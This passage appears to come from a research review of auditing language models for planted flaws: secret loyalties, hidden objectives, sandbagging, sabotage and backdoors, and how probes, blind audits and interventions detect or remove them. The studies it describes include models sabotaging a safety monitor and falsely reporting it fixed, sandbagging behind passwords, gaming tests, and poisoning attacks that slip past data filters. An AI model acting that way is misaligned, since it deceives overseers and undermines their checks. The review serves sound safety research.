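*LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project, is an early attempt at the white-box part. It uses models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and fictional principals. Each loyal model has a control trained on the same material, except for about 120 tokens in the answers, which favour the principal in the loyal model's data and are neutral in the control's. The auditor runs identical prompts through both models and trains a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to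 the principal.

One objection is that a probe can separate almost any two fine-tuned models. *LoyalLens* argues that only the loyalty can explain the gap between its two models, because their training data differ by so few tokens. This does rule out a difference in subject matter, which many comparisons with an original model cannot do. However, two training runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, so the probe's score is most informative when compared with its score on two neutral controls trained separately.

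The larger problem is that an auditor examining the Vale assistant has no twin of it with neutral answers about Vale to use as a control. The auditor could build a loyal model and its twin, train a probe on them, and apply the probe to the suspect model, but *LoyalLens* found that the direction learned for one principal did not work for another. The auditor would still have to test each suspected principal in turn, building a pair of models for each.

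*LoyalLens* wrongly presents the type of access as the only difference between its audit, which got a perfect score, and Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, which scored 0% at levels 1 to 3. It also used different models and principals, and its auditor started with a matched control, which is a far bigger hint than anything their auditors had at those levels.

Secretly loyal models built by other people can also be much easier to detect from the outside. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, from the July hackathon, is a set of ten 1.5-billion-parameter models that slant their answers towards a country, company, ideology, politician or AI executive. The best black-box technique detected them at rates from 20% to 80%. All ten rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests that each model was tested very few times. Still, the detection rate for secret loyalties is clearly not always 0%.

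### Liking a principal and acting for one

The second half of *LoyalLens* addresses what the model aims at. Someone can be fond of a politician without ever doing anything for him, and the same distinction applies to a model that praises Vale and a model that works for him. *LoyalLens* gives the model a series of choices between two options and fits the equation

*y* = α + β*m* + γ*c*,

where *y* is how strongly the model leans towards the option that favours the principal, *m* is how much the principal has at stake, and the last term adjusts for another feature of the choice. The number α measures liking, a constant lean towards the principal. The number β measures whether the lean grows as the stakes rise, as it should if the principal's interests are a reason for the model to act.

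Suppose two models each make three decisions, in which Vale has nothing, something and a great deal at stake (*m* = 0, 1, 2). If we ignore the last term, a model that leans towards him by 0.8 each time has α = 0.8 and β = 0. It favours Vale by the same amount whatever he has at stake. A model that leans by 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 has α = 0.2 and β = 0.7. This second model is more dangerous, though it seems nearly neutral when Vale has nothing at stake. An auditor who asked only casual questions about Vale would wrongly conclude that the first model was more dangerous.

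In both model families, the models in *LoyalLens* were favourable towards their principals but did not act on their behalf. A secretly loyal model is usually defined as one that advances someone's interests, so the probe, with an AUROC of 1.00, had detected something that was arguably not yet a loyalty. This fits well with the claim that attribution is harder than detection, because the probe's result did not show what the models aimed to do, and a separate experiment was needed to find out.

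### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the model's training data than questioning the model. They used the three training sets in which loyal conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data, with the rest coming from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, rated randomly sampled conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were as training data. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

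| Share of loyal conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, how many were loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

With numbers this small, one out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. But Lamerton and Roger argue that the monitor doesn't need to be precise, because a human reviewer who reads even one conversation in which an assistant coaches a user in political violence has enough reason to investigate.

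The argument still holds at much lower concentrations than they tested. Suppose a contractor slipped 300 Vale conversations into a million, and the monitor gives the top rating to half of these and to 2% of ordinary conversations. It would flag 150 Vale conversations and about 20,000 others. A reviewer picking flagged conversations at random would have to read about 134, on average, to find the first one about Vale, which would take a day or two.

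The reviewer would also find Vale's name in the conversation, along with the kind of user who triggers the behaviour and what the assistant does in response. If the company keeps records of who supplied its data, it can trace the batch to the contractor. Black-box audits needed the principal's name before they could detect anything, but here the reviewer gets the name, and most of the rest of the attribution, from the same document that reveals the problem. This is the clearest case in these experiments of work on one problem solving another.

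An outside auditor usually can't see the training data, though, and an attacker can try to make it look innocent. According to the LessWrong essay, a loyalty will probably require more examples than a simple backdoor, which would give a monitor more chances to notice it. Lamerton and Roger's comparison supports this, since their loyalty took far more training examples than the declaration of love about the sunset. But the essay also describes Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues. They told one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its short answers to general questions, and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models, including some from different families, still became pro-British when trained on what was left. Two strong defences failed to prevent it: an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked, and a second model that paraphrased every example.

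In *LoyalLens*'s terms, those models had learned to like the United Kingdom. The essay points out that this is far from working out how to advance a country's interests and when it is safe to do so. We don't yet know whether data that looks this harmless can teach a model to act for a principal, and the value of dataset monitoring against a careful attacker depends largely on the answer.

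## Blind audits: can auditors name what is wrong?

Lamerton and Roger chose how much to tell their auditors about the planted loyalty. In a blind auditing game, the auditors get no description of the flaw. A red team trains a flaw into a model and tries to hide it, then the auditors, called the blue team, get the model, some tools and a deadline. In some games they report what they think the flaw is, which tests attribution, while in others they report only which of several models have a flaw, which tests detection.

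### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for blind audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers train chat models using reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. A chat model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed mistakes, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit many of them and hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even if users dislike the result.

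Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out the objective. Between them they searched the training data, examined the features of a sparse autoencoder, and used prompting tricks to draw out information, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team could only send queries and did not work out the objective.

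This is a strong result for attribution because the winning teams named the model's aim, not just a symptom. But the invented documents explained the flaw in plain English, so a team that found them had most of the answer. A contractor who planted conversations about Senator Vale would leave no such explanation, although the conversations would still name Vale. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed.

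### AuditBench: the same game, played thousands of times

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench for an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the model the behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of teaching it to deny the behaviour (imitating cleaned-up answers, or a stronger method that also penalises confessions).

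The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with the model being audited and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses. Another AI model counts the investigation as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
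|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling of answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work in much the same way. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, the suspect responds to all of them, and the investigator reads the results. The prompts use techniques similar to those in Lamerton and Roger's static audits, such as writing the start of the suspect's answer. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

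Tools that read the model's internals never beat the best of these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker denial training. On models with the stronger denial training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average.

How the model learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, and 22.2% of the time on those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training to deny their behaviour. On that harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A planted loyalty like Vale's would more plausibly come from conversations than from documents explaining it.

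Later improvements have also come mainly on the easier models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty-steering tool with a better one and reached roughly 83% to 91% on the models that had learned from documents. Automated text completion had already reached 83% to 87% on those models without access to their internals.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 models from a smaller AuditBench set against unmodified Qwen3-14B, and only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the unmodified model did. An auditor who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find. The success rates above come from Llama models, all of which showed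 their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

AuditBench also provides little evidence about detection, because every model in it has a planted flaw. The investigator doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong, and isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A developer who received ten such guesses about a real model would still have to work out which, if any, was right.

### Evidence in hand, wrong answer

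Tools that produced good evidence often failed to raise the investigator's success rate, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also tested each tool without an investigator. A judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the tool's outputs pointed towards it.

The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When given this plain version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the automated version reliably brought out.

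Other tools misled the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as those with only chat. Half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as a drive for self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those faults instead of the planted behaviour.

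In other cases the investigator saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets peppier as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described exactly that, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

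The judge in the tool test only had to recognise evidence for a behaviour specified in advance, while the investigator had to come up with the behaviour to look for. Triggers were similarly easy to check but hard to find. This asymmetry supports the claim that attribution is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

But part of the gap comes from limited effort. The automated tools raised text completion from about 35% to 58% just by giving the investigator more and better prompts, without any new kind of access. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest investigator available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of automation to matter less as agents improve.

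### Asking only which model is bad

The clearest case of detection without attribution is a game with image classifiers. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, trained pairs of near-identical classifiers, one of which called any picture with a small red triangle in the corner a truck. On ordinary pictures, their accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The auditors, called the blue team, nudged every pixel in the direction that most increased a classifier's error, then compared how well the two classified the altered pictures. This method identified the bad classifier 82% of the time without hints and 100% of the time when the team looked only at trucks, compared with 50% for guessing, but it never revealed the red triangle.

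Their games with language models went less well. In one, the bad model told people that incurable diseases could be cured. The blue team saw at once that only one model had extra adapter weights, which revealed the tampering but not its purpose. The team noticed that this model preferred happy endings only after getting a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer. Balappanawar and colleagues still counted the round as a failure because the team never worked out what the model had learned.

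Anthropic tested its own release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and added two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the functions that detect deception return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

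Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor sorted all five models correctly. He gave a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and below 50% for each benign model. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage when summarising single conversations, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two models. Those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various erratic ways. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone if they had been compared with the normal release version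 of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

Once he had found the right conversations, he had little attribution left to do. One model's private reasoning referred to its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and every saboteur sometimes took actions that could not be explained as honest mistakes. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

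### Sandbagging: a repair that worked better than detection

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a blue team to find the sandbaggers among five models. A red team had trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could prove that the ability was still there. It had also given some models odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

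The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then 80 more with training allowed. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
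| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team got only Oak right, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a copy of the team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model that size to perform better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes to be deliberate. The team's percentages are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confidence, but its ranking of the models was also poor.

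The team missed Cedar because its wrong answers looked like those of an honest weak model. Deception probes scored Cedar as suspicious across many tasks, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

Training was much more effective. The team took one correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured how far its score on that test rose. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking challenges, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The training worked without the passwords, which were a string of unused tokens for Cedar and a two-space indent in the list of tools for Oak.

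The same training was only moderately good at detecting sandbagging, because benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 on a reasoning test. Nearly every model learned to play perfect noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain is hard to interpret. Its password unlocked only 13 points, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the planted sandbagging. With training allowed, the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

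Taylor and colleagues conclude that detecting sandbagging may be no easier than removing it, and advise developers to train it away for now. The reason is that unnecessary training does little harm. If it improves an honest model, the developer has a better estimate of what the model can do, whereas a false positive from a detector wrongly labels an honest model as sandbagging. This is good evidence against the claim that fixing misbehaviour is harder than detecting it, and it agrees with the proofs that some backdoors are easier to remove than to find.

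The repair less clearly meets the definition of remediation, which covers every input. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score, so the method works on a narrow sandbagger only if the developer happens to train on the right task. Developers testing for a known list of dangerous abilities can train on each one. The company that owns the Vale assistant has no such list, so the repair would work only if its training happened to include a conversation with an extreme Vale supporter.

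Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to repair. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model sandbagging for reasons of its own could perform well during training and go back to underperforming outside it.

### One interrogation, two scores

Few studies score both detection and attribution on the same conversations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did so in *Spilling the Beans*, where they tried to make models admit to hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gives a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it says truthfully, when asked, whether its answer was right. Hidden objectives do not come up in any of the exchanges.

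They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret instruction attached. While planning a day trip, for example, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address and keep this strictly confidential. Afterwards they asked it a fixed series of questions, starting with a multiple-choice one about whether it had a secret objective.

For detection they used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of admissions that are true) and recall *R* (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to):

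*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98, the score a model would get if it confessed 96% of the time and never confessed falsely. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0.

To measure attribution, they split each objective into three details and counted a detail as found if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. Interrogation revealed 28% to 100% of the details for the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none for the original model. On the worst task, an auditor would be almost certain that the model had a secret objective but would typically learn less than a third of what it was.

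Detection was easier than attribution on some tasks and about as easy on at least one. A single change to the model raised both scores from zero. These results support a rising order of difficulty, but they are evidence against the claim that progress on one problem does little for the next.

Confession was easier in this experiment because the secret was in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A model that has learned an aim through training may not be able to describe it. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow its instructions in general, from 72% of the time to 61% when they conflicted with the user. This may be part of why it revealed the secret, though Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

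Confessing did not much change how often the model completed its secret objectives or avoided a monitor. An auditor would have to fix the flaw separately, but here that would be trivial, because the flaw is a line in the instructions that anyone who knows about it can delete. The transfer claim looks much more plausible for flaws in the weights.

### Admitting the behaviour but not the cause

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the idea to behaviours in the weights. They started from one model *M* and made hundreds of variants, each with a small set of extra weights Δ<sub>*i*</sub> that gives it a known behaviour. They then trained a single further set of weights, *A*, that works on all the variants and makes each one describe its own behaviour. Training minimises

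*L*(*A*) = −average of log *P*(true description | question; *M* + Δ<sub>*i*</sub> + *A*).

A second round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. The auditor then adds *A* to a new variant of *M* and asks it general questions about unusual behaviour.

With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the training data of their harder models and retrained them. They now report 58% for automated text completion, so the lead may not have lasted.

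The adapters' omissions are more informative. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on a copy of the reward-model exploiter from Anthropic's original game. The model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would still have to work out that aim from a list of odd behaviours, as the three winning human teams did.

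They also tried nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes in a cipher. The method identified the harmful compliance 58% of the time but never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would not learn what triggers the behaviour. On Cedar and Oak, the adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33% of its answers, about twice the rate on models with other faults, but it did not identify what either model was hiding.

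The method needs many variants of the same starting model, *M*, and it works less well if *M* already has the flaw. For two AuditBench behaviours, the share of answers describing the flaw fell from 22–26% to 8–10% in that case.

### How much did the auditors know already?

Hints can make an auditor's search much smaller. In Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. One model had learned whether its user was male or female but denied having this information, so an auditor who guessed would be right half the time. Another followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and a third gave clues about a secret word it would never say.

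Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. It worked much less well for the secret word because training had suppressed that exact word, although asking for it in another language helped. Tools that read the model's activations usually did better than relying on its replies alone, but worse than supplying the opening words. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, which leaves little in the activations for the tools to find. In an earlier draft of the paper, the tools' results on the secret word were unrealistically good because the training data contained nothing unrelated to that word.

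A hint can also change how badly a model appears to behave. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to check whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, scoring each agent from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the same agent's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor got only a one-paragraph summary of the test. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered scores in two pairings, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

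The effect was specific to this behaviour and this description of it, and two other behaviours showed no consistent change. Still, Slater and colleagues conclude that the rate of bad behaviour Petri measures depends heavily on how researchers set up the audit. A low Petri score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't misbehave, and Lamerton and Roger's loyal models may have received some of their low scores because the auditor lacked information about what to try.

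Weak concealment also helped auditors. Before any denial training, AuditBench models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the first release, the stronger denial training cut both rates to 2% or less.

The sandbagging team had a similar experience. In a practice game, where the red team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers within 40 person-hours, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. When the red team was trying to win, the blue team had four times as long, but it cleared a sandbagger and accused all three benign models of sandbagging.

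## Intervention experiments: does the feature that detects a behaviour control it?

Some auditors in these games used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what a model was hiding. An engineer might hope to use SAEs to repair the model too. If one internal feature becomes active whenever the Vale assistant is about to encourage an extreme supporter, switching that feature off might stop the behaviour. A good detector would then provide most of the repair, and the transfer claim would be wrong.

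### Features, ablation and steering

An SAE approximates a model's activations *x* at one point as a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

The constant *b* is the same for every text, *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction of feature *j*, and *h*<sub>*j*</sub> measures how active that feature is.

Researchers use two interventions to find out what a feature does. In ablation, they set *h*<sub>*j*</sub> to zero, rebuild the activations without it and let the model continue. If the behaviour stops, the model was relying on the feature to produce it. In steering, they add a multiple of *d*<sub>*j*</sub> to the activations for an ordinary prompt. If the behaviour then appears, the feature is enough to cause it.

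A feature can predict a behaviour perfectly and still fail both tests. Suppose a trigger changes a model's two activations from (0, 0) to (3, 4), and the later layers switch to French if the second number is above 2. Either number detects the trigger without error. But setting the first to zero leaves (0, 4), and the model still switches to French because only the second number controls the language.

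Real models show the same gap. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, the model's activations separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, yet it made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. Adding the direction that separated the two groups to the activations made the model refuse less often. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that produces refusals (cosine −0.06), so adding it moved the activations slightly away from refusal. For a different behaviour, whether the model wraps JSON data in formatting marks, a single direction both predicted and controlled the outcome.

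*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a model that often missed hazards in a safety-critical task. Probes on its activations identified the hazardous cases with an AUROC of 0.98, and 3,695 SAE features were associated with hazards. Steering those features corrected none of the 79 hazards the model had missed. Another steering method corrected 19 of them but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering along probe directions corrected 0% of hallucinations across several architectures.

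*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Some features mainly reflect the input, while others mainly affect the model's output, and only the second kind steers well. Researchers usually pick features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found to be suboptimal for choosing what to steer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used the SAE's weights to predict which features would be easy to steer, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.82.

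### LLM Forensics: separate features for separate jobs

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside a backdoor. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. If an English text ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another Latin phrase makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and a language-identification program can check whether the model switched languages.

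*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) had earlier mapped the French backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model. It found that attention heads in the early layers gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. The signal then travels through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) turns it into French words. The backdoor depended on this signal in layers 17 to 26, but probes trained to recognise French classified the text there as English, so an auditor relying on those probes would have missed the signal.

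Corrupting that last position at any layer stopped the switch completely but also damaged the model's other abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) had already found that the triggers reuse the components that normally handle language, so the damage is unsurprising. Antoun and colleagues wanted a smaller target, so they trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds to.

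They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 ordinary documents to find features specific to the trigger. The translation requests help rule out features that respond to any request for French. They called a feature a detector if it had a high F1 score on this comparison, and a causal handle only if it also stopped the language switch when ablated or caused the switch when steered.

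The table gives the best result at each site in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts per test.

| Trigger | Site | Detection (F1) | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
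| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites had features that detected the behaviour perfectly, but only edits to the residual stream gave any real control over it. An auditor who chose a feature to edit by its detection score alone could easily have picked one with little or no effect on the behaviour.

Features near the end of the model have a third role, tracking the language already chosen. The best French feature in the final layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from them. Steering it produced almost no French, and ablating it along with two similar features changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%. All three had scored highly on a gradient-based estimate of their influence on the next word, so even a measure designed to approximate ablation was wrong here.

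Conversely, features that detect a behaviour poorly can still control it. In layer 12 of the 1-billion-parameter model, no feature detected the German trigger with an F1 above 0.25, but ablating a set of these weak detectors cut the rate of German by 86 percentage points. Researchers may also be able to suppress a behaviour without being able to cause it. In a layer-by-layer test of both models' residual streams, steering produced German at most 1% of the time, even in layers where ablation suppressed it. Antoun and colleagues suspect that steering failed because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

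These results required a lot of prior knowledge. The SAEs in the table were trained on data in which 1% of examples contained a trigger. When the training data contained no triggers, some features could switch clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. However, passing the activations through those SAEs broke the backdoor before any ablation, so the researchers could not tell whether the features were part of it. In layer 26, where the backdoor survived, ablation only reduced French responses from 75% to 39% and German responses from 92% to 39%, and the researchers still needed triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate. In this study, attribution had to come before control, which fits the rising order of difficulty but contradicts the claim that progress on one job does little for the next.

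### Removing the attention heads behind a backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, report a much simpler mechanism. By attribution they mean localisation, in this case finding which attention heads carry a backdoor. They planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-parameter models and measured each head's importance as follows:

1. Run triggered prompts and record the head's average output, *ā*.
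2. Run a clean prompt *x*, but replace the head's output with *ā*.
3. Measure how much more likely the planted reply *y*′ becomes.

The score is the change in average probability per token, where |*y*′| is the number of tokens in the reply:

score = *P*(*y*′ | *x*, head set to *ā*)<sup>1/|*y*′|</sup> − *P*(*y*′ | *x*)<sup>1/|*y*′|</sup>.

A few heads scored far above the rest, and one in the Llama model raised the probability by about 20 percentage points on its own. Yu and colleagues then tried two ways of suppressing the backdoor. The first was to remove the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. The second was to subtract the sum of those heads' average outputs from the activations at a single layer and position.

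| Model | What the trigger does | ASR before | Heads removed | Sum subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Changes a news label | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2 7B | Produces a fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Unlocks harmful answers | 76% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Changes a news label | 92% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Produces a fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unlocks harmful answers | 79% | 54% | 56% |

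The abstract and the version listed for ICML 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both claim a reduction of over 90% from removing heads, but only two of the six backdoors showed a reduction that large. Subtraction worked better in most cases, though the table gives its result at the best layer, and finding that layer requires triggered prompts.

Other backdoors seem to rely less on a few heads. In Gaperon, no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* found that models store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly across their MLP layers, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. If so, removing heads weakens the signal but leaves the link in place, which may be why the fixed refusals survived so well.

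### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

The fixed-refusal backdoor makes a model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". The attack success rate counts only replies that contain this exact wording, so a model that switches to "We are sorry" counts as cured even though the user still gets no help.

An independent replication of the experiments on both models shows how much this matters. After removing 32 heads from Llama, the replication tested it on 256 new triggered prompts:

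- 167 replies contained the exact sentence, giving an ASR of 65%. By this measure, the repair had worked on the other 89.
- 58 of those 89 replies were variations on "We are sorry".
- Nearly all the rest were also refusals or otherwise bad answers. Judged by whether the model was helping users again, the repair had removed only about 1% of the backdoor's effect.

The replication therefore used a stricter measure, which compares the share of good answers after the repair with the share the model gives when there is no trigger:

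behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers after repair / good answers expected).

Subtraction cut the Llama model's ASR to about 5% on the original measure, but its behavioural ASR was 54%. The model gave good answers to only 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, and the behavioural ASR is 1 − 30.5/65.6. Qwen gave good answers to 20.7%, compared with an expected 73.8%, so its behavioural ASR was 72%, compared with about 25% on the original measure.

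The best layer for intervening also depended on the measure. Subtracting at layer 20 gave the lowest ordinary ASR in Llama, but 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the planted sentence with two words missing. Subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20. Removing heads also made both models start to refuse harmless requests on ordinary prompts, and this damage began no later than the benefit.

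An AI model graded the replies in the replication, and a hand check of 280 replies found it about 95% accurate. The criticism is convincing for the fixed-refusal backdoor, the only one it covers. It applies less directly to the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a refusal in any wording is the right response to a harmful request. But gibberish would also count as a success there, and changing a news article's label from one wrong label to another would count as a cure. To rule this out, someone would have to check answer quality for those backdoors too.

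### One mechanism behind many backdoors?

Mahmoud and colleagues built a detector on SAE features that did fairly well on backdoors it had not been trained on. In the same study, they tried to use such features for control. They compared backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the clean model on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features whose activity changed most. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors, and the researchers tested these five on other backdoors too.

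The table reports the best feature for each backdoor, so the best detection and suppression results may come from different features.

| Backdoor | Detection (AUROC) | Largest cut in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0.87 | 98% |
| Writes a fixed threatening message | 0.76 | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.91 | 100% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.68 | 81% |
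| Flips a sentiment label, fine-tuned in | 0.85 | 96% |
| Flips a sentiment label, edited into the weights | 0.52 | 42% |

These results are nearly the opposite of those from Gaperon, where features that detected the trigger perfectly often gave no control. Here, features with mediocre detection scores suppressed most of the behaviour, which counts against the idea that fixing is always harder than detecting. The overlap between backdoors is good evidence that some of them share a mechanism.

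However, no single feature worked in every case. Suppressing one feature eliminated the false refusals but did nothing for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and suppressing another did almost the reverse. An auditor would need prompts containing the trigger to learn which feature to suppress. The scores also measure only whether the planted behaviour disappeared, so Mahmoud and colleagues are right to describe steering as mainly a diagnostic tool.

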